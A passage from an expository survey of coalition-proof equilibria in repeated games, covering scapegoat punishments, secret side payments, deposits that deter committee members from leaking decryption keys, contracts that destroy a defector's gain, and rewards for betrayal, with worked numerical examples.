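The number of rounds L grows with δ so that δᴸ stays close to a fixed number κ below 1. If κ is 0.8, L is 3 when δ is 0.9 and 23 when δ is 0.99. The harsh phase accounts for about a fifth of the scapegoat's discounted future however patient the scapegoat is, while the gain from one round of deviation shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, so the scapegoat always loses by joining once δ is high enough. By the same comparison, the punishers carry out the punishment, since each would rather finish punishing someone else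 than become the next scapegoat.

A simpler scheme of this kind sustains the agreement in which agents 1 and 2 supply agent 3 for nothing. To punish an agent, the other two permanently stop dealing with it and exchange with each other. If agents 1 and 2 cut off agent 3, each would get 3 in that round instead of 2. Agent 2 would gain from this, since it would also get 3 in every later round by exchanging with agent 3. But agent 1 would be the scapegoat and get 0 in every later round, so it refuses if 3(1 − δ) ≤ 2, or equivalently δ ≥ 1/3.

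Protecting the punishment itself takes more patience. While agent 1 is excluded, it could send agent 2 a value, without getting one back, if agent 2 cheats agent 3. Agent 2 would then receive two values, send nothing, and get 8 in that round instead of 3. Agent 1 would lose 1, but would soon be exchanging with agent 3 while agent 2 took its place as scapegoat. Agent 2 refuses if 8(1 − δ) is at most 3, so δ must be at least 5/8. At that level, no other coalition can profitably block either.

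This agreement therefore fails Aumann's test but passes Ali and Liu's. If agents 1 and 2 could bind themselves to exchange only with each other forever, they would get 3 each instead of 2, and punishing a scapegoat could not prevent it. Here the threat works because agent 1 expects agent 2 to abandon their exchange after one round. In the 2020 version, Ali and Liu note that the argument would still hold if a coalition could commit to a limited number of deviations, though the agents might then have to be more patient.

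Coalition-proof equilibrium ignores joint deviations that some of the members would themselves undermine. Ali and Liu define a version of their concept that does the same. They show that it has the same payoff floor as the original and that patient agents can again sustain everything strictly above it, so the choice between the two versions matters mainly for impatient agents.

### Members whose interests coincide completely

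Scapegoating fails if one company owns agents 1 and 2 and each cares only about their combined payoff. Any penalty for agent 1 then hurts agent 2 equally, and any reward for agent 2 also benefits agent 1, so the two cannot have separate penalties and the first step of the proof fails. A plan can still punish them as a pair, but it cannot push their combined payoff below what they can secure by acting together.

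In the three-agent example, this pair can always secure a total of 6 by exchanging with each other. An agreement that has them supply agent 3 for nothing gives them only 4, so it fails however patient the agents are. The company's two agents can trust each other to exchange in every round, just as members of Aumann's coalitions can.

In an extreme case from Fudenberg and Maskin, three agents each get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Subgame perfection guarantees each of them only 1/4 on average. By Ali and Liu's definition, the three form one group whose coalitional minmax is 1, because together they can always match. Every perfect coalitional equilibrium therefore gives each of them 1.

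The scapegoat scheme fails in this way only if the preferences of agents 1 and 2 align exactly. If they rank even a few outcomes differently, the theorem provides separate penalties, but these penalties may differ only slightly, and the required δ may be very close to 1.

### Dividing a dollar when one player has a veto

Ali and Liu illustrate their theory with three players who divide a dollar in every round. Player 1 can veto any change to the division, but needs player 2 or player 3 to make one. The coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} can therefore impose any division they like.

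If the players divide only one dollar, the only stable division is (1, 0, 0), where player 1 gets everything. In any other division, player 2 or player 3 has some of the money, and player 1 can join with the other one to take it and split it. (1, 0, 0) is stable because no coalition can act without player 1, who already has the whole dollar.

Now suppose the players agree on (0, ½, ½) in every round and revert to (1, 0, 0) forever if anyone blocks. Player 1 would like to block and can offer player 2 the entire dollar for that round. Player 2 would get 1 now and nothing later, so it refuses if

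(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0 ≤ ½,

that is, if δ is at least ½. The same calculation applies to player 3. The threat is credible because (1, 0, 0) is stable even in a single round. The players who do not have a veto protect the equal split by turning down player 1's offers, although the threatened punishment would benefit player 1.

The threat of reverting to (1, 0, 0) sustains every division that gives players 2 and 3 at least 1 − δ each. At δ = 0.9, for example, player 1 can get anything from 0 to 0.8. More flexible punishments sustain more divisions. Ali and Liu show that when δ is at least ½, the players can sustain exactly those divisions in which each coalition able to block gets at least 1 − δ in total.

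At δ = 0.9, the players can therefore sustain (0.1, 0, 0.9), even though player 2 gets nothing and would join player 1 for a few cents. If player 1 offers player 2 part of the next dollar, the players make player 1 the scapegoat and switch to (0, ½, ½). Player 1 then gets less than a dollar once and nothing later, which is worth less than getting 0.1 every round. The choice of scapegoat thus depends on how the coalition divides what it takes.

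The example also shows how partly shared interests weaken a particular threat. Suppose player 2 values each dollar player 1 receives at w dollars. Reverting to (1, 0, 0) then leaves player 2 with w per round instead of 0, and the threat protects (0, ½, ½) only if δ is at least 1/(2(1 − w)). The threshold is 2/3 for w = 0.25 and about 0.83 for w = 0.4. Once w reaches ½, the threat no longer works and must be replaced with another, such as giving more of the dollar to player 3.

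### Payments that everyone can see

Payments between coalition members seem to defeat the scapegoat scheme. If everyone knows that agent 1 will be punished, its partners can compensate it in advance. As δ approaches 1, the gain from one round stays fixed, but future payoffs matter so much that partners who benefit from the punishment may be willing to pay a great deal.

If everyone sees the payments, the plan can take them into account. Ali and Liu's plan punishes the coalition member who gets the least, after payments, in the round of the deviation. Partners who compensate agent 1 then have less, and one of them may become the scapegoat. Whatever the members pay one another, the one with the least cannot have more than an equal share of the coalition's total. This limits the scapegoat's immediate gain, so a patient scapegoat still refuses to join the deviation.

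Public payments can make coalitions easier to deter. Suppose two firms have separate owners but their profits always rise and fall together. Without payments, any penalty that hurts one firm also hurts the other. With payments, the plan can require one firm to pay the other, which gives them opposed interests. Ali and Liu prove that patient agents can then sustain any feasible payoffs above the individual minmax payoffs, even when agents' interests are otherwise aligned. This requires each agent to care about its own money, whereas two machines with the same owner would be indifferent to payments between them.

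### Secret payments

The result changes if members can pay one another secretly. Ali and Liu assume that everyone still sees who blocked and what they did, but that future play cannot depend on what the members paid each other. For a coalition C that can make such payments, they define a minmax value in terms of its total payoff:

V̲(C) = min over defaults a of [ max over outcomes a′ that C can reach from a of Σ vᵢ(a′) ],

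where the sum runs over the members of C. They prove that every equilibrium gives C at least this total, whatever the discount factor.

The argument treats the coalition C as a single agent. If a plan gave C less than its minmax value, C could raise its total payoff by playing its best reply in every round. The one-shot deviation principle then implies that, after some history, C can raise its total payoff by deviating once. Secret payments can divide this gain so that every member benefits, and because nobody else sees them, they do not affect later play. The members need not promise each other anything about the future, because a payment today can compensate each of them for any later losses under the plan.

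In the divided-dollar example with δ = 0.9, an agreement to split each dollar (0, ½, ½) is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 dollars to player 2 today. If players 1 and 2 block and player 2 takes the next dollar, reversion to (1, 0, 0) gives player 1 future payoffs worth 9 dollars. Player 1 can secretly pay 5 dollars of its own to player 2. Player 2 then has 6 dollars instead of 5, and player 1 has 4 instead of nothing.

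If the payment were public, the plan could make player 1 the scapegoat and give it nothing in later rounds, so player 1 would not pay. If the payment is secret, outsiders cannot tell which of the two players accepted a loss in that round.

A different threat does not help. If the punishment were to give every later dollar to player 3, players 1 and 2 could block each time and share the dollar. Their joint minmax value is 1, so together they always get the whole dollar and player 3 gets nothing. If players 1 and 3 can also pay each other secretly, player 2 gets nothing for the same reason, so (1, 0, 0) is the only split that can be sustained.

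To pay the bribe, player 1 must have, or be able to borrow, several times the amount at stake in one round. At δ = 0.99, the agreement is worth 50 dollars to player 2, so the secret payment must exceed 49 dollars. If player 1 could offer only the current dollar, the threat of reverting to (1, 0, 0) would still protect the equal split. Ali and Liu place no limit on payments, so their result applies to coalitions with plenty of money or credit. Accomplices who can reward each other only with small favours at their next meeting may be unable to offer such a bribe.

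Their model also excludes plans in which members later reveal what they paid. In the 2020 version, Ali and Liu let agents talk about secret payments and find the same minimum for coalitions in a restricted class of equilibria. They leave open what would happen if members' private knowledge could affect play in other ways.

The table compares what sufficiently patient agents can sustain in the two examples. In the last column, every pair can make secret payments, but all three agents together cannot.

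| Agreement | No payments | Public payments | Secret payments within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 supply agent 3 for nothing | yes | yes | no |
| All three agents exchange with one another | yes | yes | yes |
| Players divide the dollar (0, ½, ½) | yes | yes | no |
| Player 1 takes the whole dollar | yes | yes | yes |

Secret payments therefore do not rule out all cooperation. When all three agents exchange, each pair gets a total of 12, twice the 6 it can secure without the third agent. If a pair cheats, the third agent can stop sending to both. This lowers the pair's combined payoff, so the plan no longer needs to single out one of them for punishment.

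A theorem in the 2020 version sets a stricter condition when all agents together can also pay one another secretly. An equilibrium must then prescribe an outcome with the highest possible total payoff after every history, even as a punishment, because otherwise the agents would all agree to deviate and share the gain. In the two-agent exchange, both must therefore always send. Either agent could then withhold in every round, refuse to pay any fine, and still get 4 each time. Both agents would need at least 4 per round to comply, but their total is only 6, so no plan is an equilibrium.

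In Ali and Liu's 2026 model of a labour market, firms and identical workers match in every round, and wages are payments between a firm and its workers. Suppose there are three workers and two firms. The first worker at firm A adds a surplus of 10 and the second adds 6. At firm B, the first adds 8 and the second adds 5. Any further worker at either firm adds less than 5. The best allocation sends two workers to firm A and one to firm B, for a total surplus of 24.

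If wages are private, each worker gets between 5 and 6. Below 5, firm B could profitably hire another worker away from firm A, and above 6, firm A would do better to let one go. If wages are public, patient firms and workers can sustain any division of the 24 in which everyone gets something. Firms can agree to keep wages near 0 and respond to poaching with a wage war. Workers can instead hold out for nearly all of the 24, each refusing tempting offers because accepting one would end the high wages. Whether workers benefit from public wages therefore depends on which agreement they and the firms reach.

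### What the punishers need to see

Choosing a scapegoat requires observing who deviated. Ali and Liu assume that everyone sees which coalition blocked, but they add in the 2020 version that this is unnecessary when each agent chooses its own actions. It is then enough to see whose actions departed from the plan and punish one of those agents. The punishers do not have to identify the ringleader or the entire coalition. If agent 4 helps agent 1 cheat and they cannot pay each other, punishing agent 1 is enough, even if nobody learns of agent 4's part.

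However, the scapegoat must belong to the coalition, and all punishers must blame the same agent. If the coalition can frame an outsider, no member has a reason to refuse to join. If some punishers blame agent 1 and others blame agent 2, they follow different parts of the plan and may mistake one another's punishments for new breaches.

In a network, an accomplice can prevent this step by blocking the report. Agent 3 has seen no departure from the plan, so it keeps sending to agent 1. Patience does not help, because agent 1 never becomes the scapegoat.

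The punishment loses its protection in the same way. When everyone sees all actions, an agent who pardons the scapegoat becomes the next scapegoat. In Vilaça and Rodrigues's network, pardons stay private, so pairs who can pay each other defeat every protocol there once a punishment is due. The three agents who see all exchanges, however, can deter such pairs even when the payments are secret.

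## How coalition size changes the temptation and the penalty needed

An agreement that withstands every coalition of up to three agents also withstands every pair, so the test gets stricter as the size limit k rises. But the largest coalitions are not necessarily the hardest to deter. An extra member may help hide a breach or raise its value, but may also suffer from the breach, have more to lose if caught, or betray the others.

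### Withholding from a common pool

In a public goods game, each of n players has one unit and decides whether to put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r between 1 and n, and all players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. A player who withholds keeps 1 and loses r/n, its share of what its own unit would have produced.

If m players withhold together, each keeps 1 but loses rm/n, because each also misses its share of what the others' units would have produced. Their joint gain for the round is

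m(1 − rm/n),

which is positive only if r is below n/m. With six players and r = 4, a lone defector gains 1/3, two together lose 2/3, and three together lose 3. A defector who recruits a partner takes on someone whom the breach also hurts.

In a large group with a small r, the joint gain rises and then falls as the coalition grows. The table gives the gains for 100 players and r = 4.

| Players who withhold | Gain per member | Joint gain |
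|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 6.24 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.20 | −6.00 |

The joint gain peaks at 12 or 13 members, but the gain per member falls from the start. If everyone else responds to a breach by withholding forever, each culprit loses a payoff of 3 in every later round. That loss deters a lone defector if δ is at least about 0.24, and a coalition of 12 if δ is at least about 0.15. A lone defector is therefore harder to deter than the coalition, even though the coalition gains more in total.

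Li and Hao (2018), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, look for strategies that let a single player keep the whole group cooperating. They call a strategy cooperation-enforcing if it contributes in the first round, keeps contributing as long as everyone does, and leaves every opponent with less than the full-cooperation payoff unless all players get exactly that payoff.

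Cooperation-enforcing strategies, such as grim trigger, exist only if r is greater than n/2. A single enforcer can punish a defector only by withholding its own unit, which reduces the defector's payoff by r/n per round. The defector gains 1 − r/n per round, so the punishment outweighs the gain only if r/n exceeds one half.

Li and Hao then prove that if a cooperation-enforcing strategy exists, it resists collusion. For a coalition of m players, k of whom contribute, they calculate an average gain of

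(m − k)(n − mr)/(mn).

This is positive only if r is below n/m, so it cannot be positive for two or more players when r is above n/2. In the proof, the outsiders keep contributing, so collusion fails here even without punishment.

Their definition also covers a harder case, in which some members sacrifice themselves for another. Suppose there are six players and r = 4, and one player withholds forever while four accomplices contribute forever. The remaining player uses grim trigger and withholds from the second round on, so the culprit then gets 2.67 per round instead of 3. Because the definition limits every opponent's payoff whatever the other opponents do, the agreement is k-resilient for every k up to n − 1.

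These results assume that the players repeat the game forever and care only about their average payoff, without discounting. They also assume that everyone sees how many players contributed and that each contribution adds the same amount to the pool. With discounting, self-sacrificing accomplices raise the discount factor δ needed to deter the culprit. With their help, the culprit gains 1/3 in the first round and loses 1/3 in every later one, so δ must be at least 1/2. If the culprit acts alone and all five others withhold in response, it loses 3 in every later round, and a δ of 0.1 is enough.

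Li and Hao also ran simulations with three players and r = 2. One player contributed whenever both others had contributed in the previous round. Cooperation collapsed when the other two learned independently by trial and error, but they came to contribute fully when they learned as an alliance against a strategy announced in advance. Cooperation was the best plan for the alliance, and learning jointly helped its members find it.

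In the exchanges of Vilaça and Rodrigues, by contrast, the harm from a breach falls on a single neighbour. If ten agents all meet in one round, a coalition of m agents that cheats every outsider saves m(10 − m) in total, which is 9 for one agent, 25 for five and 9 for nine. Each new member leaves the others one fewer agent to cheat, so the saving per member falls from 9 to 1.

Accomplices can still make deterrence harder by delaying the report. In the earlier example with a penance of 20, accomplices raised the deadline ρ from 4 rounds to 7. A lone agent saves at most 9, so a δ of 0.82 is enough to deter it. Each member of a coalition of three saves less, at most 7, but the later deadline raises the required δ to 0.86.

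### Selling a shared secret

Some groups can gain nothing by colluding until they reach a certain size. On a blockchain, traders can profit by reading other people's pending orders and placing their own first, which is called front-running. One defence is to encrypt the orders and divide the key among a committee so that, say, any five of nine members can decrypt them. The members should decrypt only after the sequence of transactions is fixed. A coalition needs at least five members before it can decrypt the orders early and sell access to a front-runner.

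Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, ask how large a penalty deters such a sale. Their model has four ingredients:

- **Who can leak:** a list of coalitions that can decrypt. Adding members to a coalition on the list always gives another coalition on the list.
- **What a round is worth:** the amount vₛ(S) that coalition S can earn from early access to the data of round s.
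- **How far a leak reaches:** the set R(S, t) of rounds that a buyer can read after S leaks in round t.
- **What a leak costs:** a one-time penalty P(S), such as the loss of a deposit.

Coalition members can pay one another. A leak becomes public and ends the leakers' part in the system, so each coalition leaks at most once. Lin and colleagues call a coalition deterred if, after any history without a leak, no strategy gives it a higher total payoff than staying honest forever. Honest conduct is "coalition-safe" if every coalition is deterred.

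A coalition's only real decision is when to leak, since nothing else it does in the model affects its payoff. It is therefore deterred exactly when, for every round t,

P(S) ≥ Σ δˢ⁻ᵗ vₛ(S),

where the sum runs over the rounds s in R(S, t).

If the committee never changes its key, one leak exposes every later round. If each round is worth a constant v, the penalty must then be at least v/(1 − δ). In an example from Lin and colleagues, access is worth $50,000 per epoch (the period for which the committee might use one key) and δ is 0.95.

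| What one leak opens | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| One epoch | $50,000 |
| Four epochs | about $185,500 |
| All later epochs | $1,000,000 |

Patience makes deterrence harder here, because a leaker pays the penalty once and gains later. When δ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the penalty needed to deter the permanent leak rises from $1 million to $5 million. In a repeated exchange, a higher δ strengthens the threat, because a cheat gains once and loses later.

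Expulsion from a well-paid committee restores the usual effect of patience, because the members then lose future income too. If five members leak and lose their pay from the next epoch on, pay of about $10,500 each per epoch is enough to deter them at δ = 0.95, and slightly less at higher δ.

A designer can also limit how much a leaked key can decrypt by changing the key every epoch, but this works only if the members hold no secret that reveals other epochs' keys. In Shutter, which changes keys this way, the committee derives each epoch's key from a long-lived one. A coalition that can sell one epoch's key can therefore also sell the means to obtain later ones, so the penalty has to be large enough to deter the larger sale.

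Lin and colleagues illustrate the size of the penalty using measured profits from 196,691 attacks on the Ethereum blockchain. For a key that serves 32 blocks of transactions, the median profit of $24 per attack implies a penalty of $770, and the largest observed profit implies about $643,000. They treat these figures as a stress test, since a future leak could earn more than past attacks did.

### Which coalition sets the deposit

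Suppose every committee member posts the same deposit and every leaker loses it. If a leak by m members is worth λₘ in total, then to deter leaks, each deposit must be at least the largest value of λₘ/m among the coalitions that can leak.

If any five of nine members can together open everything, and a leak is worth $50,000 in total however many take part, each member must deposit $10,000 for five leakers to lose as much as they gain. Nine leakers would lose $90,000 for the same $50,000, so the smallest coalition that can leak is the hardest to deter.

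This changes if extra members bring access to more data. Suppose each epoch is worth $7,000, there is no discounting, and larger coalitions hold enough shares to open more epochs. Five members can open five epochs, six can open six, seven or eight can open eight, and all nine can open nine. The value per member is $7,000 for every size except seven, where it is $8,000. The deposit must therefore be large enough to deter coalitions of seven, which are neither the smallest nor the largest.

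Equal deposits can be wasteful when some members are more dangerous than others. Suppose any two of three agents can leak together, and a leak is worth 100 if agent 1 takes part, because agent 1 knows the best buyer, and 40 otherwise. To deter every coalition, equal deposits have to be 50 each, or 150 in total. Deposits of 80 for agent 1 and 20 for each of the others work too, and total only 120. Lin and colleagues show that finding the cheapest deposits is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with one constraint for each coalition that can leak.

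### When leakers may escape the penalty

A risk-neutral coalition that pays a fine f with probability p compares the expected fine, pf, with the value of the leak. In Lin and colleagues' example, a 40% chance of a $500,000 fine gives an expected fine of $200,000. This easily deters the coalition from selling one epoch and narrowly deters it from selling four, but it is only a fifth of the expected fine needed to deter a permanent leak.

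Evidence may also build up while the buyer uses the leaked key. Suppose each epoch brings a 10% chance of tracing the leak, and the coalition pays a single fine when the leak is traced. With δ at 0.95, a $500,000 fine has an expected present value of about $345,000, but deterring a permanent leak would take a fine of $1.45 million. As δ approaches 1, the value of the leak grows without limit, while the expected penalty never exceeds the fine. A separate charge of $50,000 for every epoch in which the buyer reads would deter the leak at any δ below 1.

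Under Lin and colleagues' main formula, the whole coalition is penalized for a leak. They point out that if tracing exposes only the members whose shares the buyer received, a coalition can leak through a small subgroup and divide the proceeds. In the example with three agents, agent 1 can find the buyer while agents 2 and 3 supply the shares. The three together gain 100 and lose only the deposits of agents 2 and 3, which are 20 each. To prevent this, every pair's deposits must total at least 100, so the cheapest solution is again 50 from each agent.

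The problem gets worse if nobody identifies the leakers, because they would stay on the committee, receive the new keys and be able to leak again. Lin and colleagues note that if a coalition could keep leaking after being charged once, the penalty would have to cover all later rounds, even if the key changed every epoch.

### Contracts that destroy a defector's gain

Players who expect a dilemma can agree beforehand on what defectors will lose. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) studies contracts under which a defector gives up part of its payoff and nobody else receives it.

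Fligler's definition of an n-player prisoner's dilemma is demanding because it requires any two players to face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma whatever the others choose.

The table shows one of Fligler's three-player games, in which defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1. The right-hand column adds a contract under which each defector loses 2. Payoffs are for players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

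| Who defects | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Player 1 | 8, 5, 3 | 6, 5, 3 |
| Player 2 | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 6, 4 |
| Player 3 | 5, 5, 8 | 5, 5, 6 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 5, 6, 1 | 3, 4, 1 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 6, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 2, 6, 5 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Everybody | 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |

Without the contract, each player gains by defecting alone, but no pair raises its combined payoff by defecting. With the contract, every player gets less than 7 unless all three cooperate.

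Fligler proves that a penalty can enforce full cooperation among any number of players. If each player can only cooperate or defect, the penalty must exceed the most that a player can ever gain by defecting instead of cooperating. With such a penalty, full cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is a strong equilibrium even when coalition members can pay one another.

The main steps of the proof also give a stronger result. The agreement is k-resilient for every k, so the penalty does not have to grow with the size of the coalition. With the contract in force, a defector who switches to cooperation raises its own payoff, and in such a dilemma it also raises everyone else's. If the defectors in any joint deviation switch back one at a time, every player gains at each step, so no member of any coalition can do better than under full cooperation.

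Outside such dilemmas, a contract that deters every lone defector may not deter two players who defect together. In another of Fligler's examples, three players get 8 each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets only 3, but two defectors get 11 each and leave the third player with 1. If all three defect, they get 2 each.

| Defectors | Joint gain without a contract |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 6 |
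| 3 | −18 |

The same rule sets the penalty at 2, because a player never gains more than 1 by changing its own choice. Two players who defect together still get 9 each after that penalty, more than the 8 they get by cooperating. A penalty above 3 would deter them. A designer who checks only single players and the whole group would miss the pair's incentive to defect, since neither a single player nor the whole group gains by defecting.

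The penalty should also go to nobody, because a fine that one coalition member pays to another leaves the coalition's total payoff unchanged. Fligler describes a dilemma in which players 1 and 2 get 7 each if both cooperate, while player 1 gets 16 and player 2 gets 5 if player 1 defects alone. A penalty of 10 leaves player 1 with 6. If the contract pays this 10 to player 2, player 2 ends up with 15 and can return 2 to player 1, so both get more than 7. If the contract destroys the 10, the pair gets 11 in total, which is less than the 14 they get by cooperating.

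Players may also be tempted to not sign the contract and let the others bind themselves. Fligler's solution makes the contract take effect only if everyone signs. Signing is then each player's best choice whatever the others do.

### Rewards for betraying the coalition

A designer can also give coalition members a reason to turn on one another. *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) shows that a designer can do this for any Nash equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs. The designer may add new actions and attach any payoffs to them, but must leave the players, the original actions and their payoffs unchanged.

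In the first example, three pirates share 300 coins. Each gets 100 unless exactly two of them defect, in which case the defectors get 150 each and the third gets nothing. A pirate therefore gains by defecting only if exactly one other pirate defects too. The designer then adds the option to betray. If one pirate defects, another betrays and the third cooperates, the betrayer kills the defector and takes all 300 coins. Two pirates who plan to defect together must now fear that the other will betray them.

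The pirates' cooperation is now semi-strong, as defined in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, the full version of the same paper, because if two pirates planned to defect together, either would gain by abandoning the plan alone. It is still not a strong equilibrium, because two pirates who trusted each other could defect and get 150 each.

If the equilibrium specifies exactly what each player does, it can be enforced by adding one action, which is to report that somebody else has deviated. A lone reporter who is right gets more than any payoff in the original game, and the deviators get less than any payoff in that game. A player who reports falsely faces an equally severe punishment, as do two players who both report.

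This doesn't work if the players are supposed to randomise, because any single action could come from a player who is following the equilibrium. For this case, Geffner and Tennenholtz let players bet on each other's actions. If the equilibrium assigns probability p to an action, a correct bet on it gains 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. On average, betting on an honest player therefore earns nothing, while betting on an action that a player chooses with a higher probability q earns q − p. Whenever someone bets correctly on a player's action, that player also loses a large amount C.

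Suppose three players each vote 0 or 1 and get 1 if they are in the majority. If all vote at random, each gets 0.75 on average. Two colluders who always vote 0 get 1 each. If betting is allowed, each colluder can earn another 0.5 by betting that its partner will vote 0. If C is 3 and both bet, each ends up with 1 + 0.5 − 3 = −1.5. If neither bets, each has a reason to start betting.

The result covers coalitions of every size, because a coalition's plan fails as soon as one member would gain by abandoning it. If players have correlated private information, they may need to bet on the joint actions of all the others, since each player's actions may look normal on their own. *Pay or Play* (2013) describes a class of games that need no additions, because every Nash equilibrium is already semi-strong. In these games, one of the strategies has a fixed payoff.

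In the enlarged game for players without private information, no other equilibrium gives anyone more than the original one, but other equilibria can still exist, including some with pointless bets that hurt the player they target. The required size of the promised rewards and penalties is also an open question. Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest that a designer could bluff, since rational players would never use the new actions. But a coalition that saw through the bluff would no longer fear betrayal.

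Bets, like Ali and Liu's scapegoats, don't protect against two machines with one owner, because neither machine would bet against the other. Fligler's contracts still work in that case, because each defection reduces the owner's total.

### What an outside enforcer has to see

The four schemes differ in who imposes the penalty and what that party has to know.

| Scheme | Who imposes the penalty | What they must observe |
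|---|---|---|
| Li and Hao | the other players | how many players contributed |
| Lin and colleagues | an authority that can take deposits or impose fines | that a leak occurred and, often enough, who was behind it |
| Fligler | an authority that can destroy goods or keep them from all players | what each player did |
| Geffner and Tennenholtz | a designer who can pay rewards and impose losses | what each player did, including reports and bets |

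Li and Hao's players need no outside enforcer and do not have to know who withheld, because their punishment hurts everybody. With bets, the designer has to see each action but does not have to judge whether it was a deviation. Coalition members know their own plan, so they make that judgement when they decide whether to bet.

An enforcer who saw every exchange in Vilaça and Rodrigues's network could achieve 2-resilience, which no protocol there can. Suppose agents 1 and 2 exchange values with β = 4, and a contract destroys 1.5 of an agent's payoff each time it withholds a value. Withholding saves the agent 1 but loses it 1.5, so even the private gifts that ruled out 2-resilience are no longer profitable.

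But exchanges in that network are private, so the enforcer would have to rely on complaints. A partner who agreed to the gift would not complain, so 2-resilience would fail again. An honest victim would complain, and no accomplice could block the report if the victim could reach the enforcer directly. But the enforcer would still have only the conflicting accounts of the victim and the culprit.
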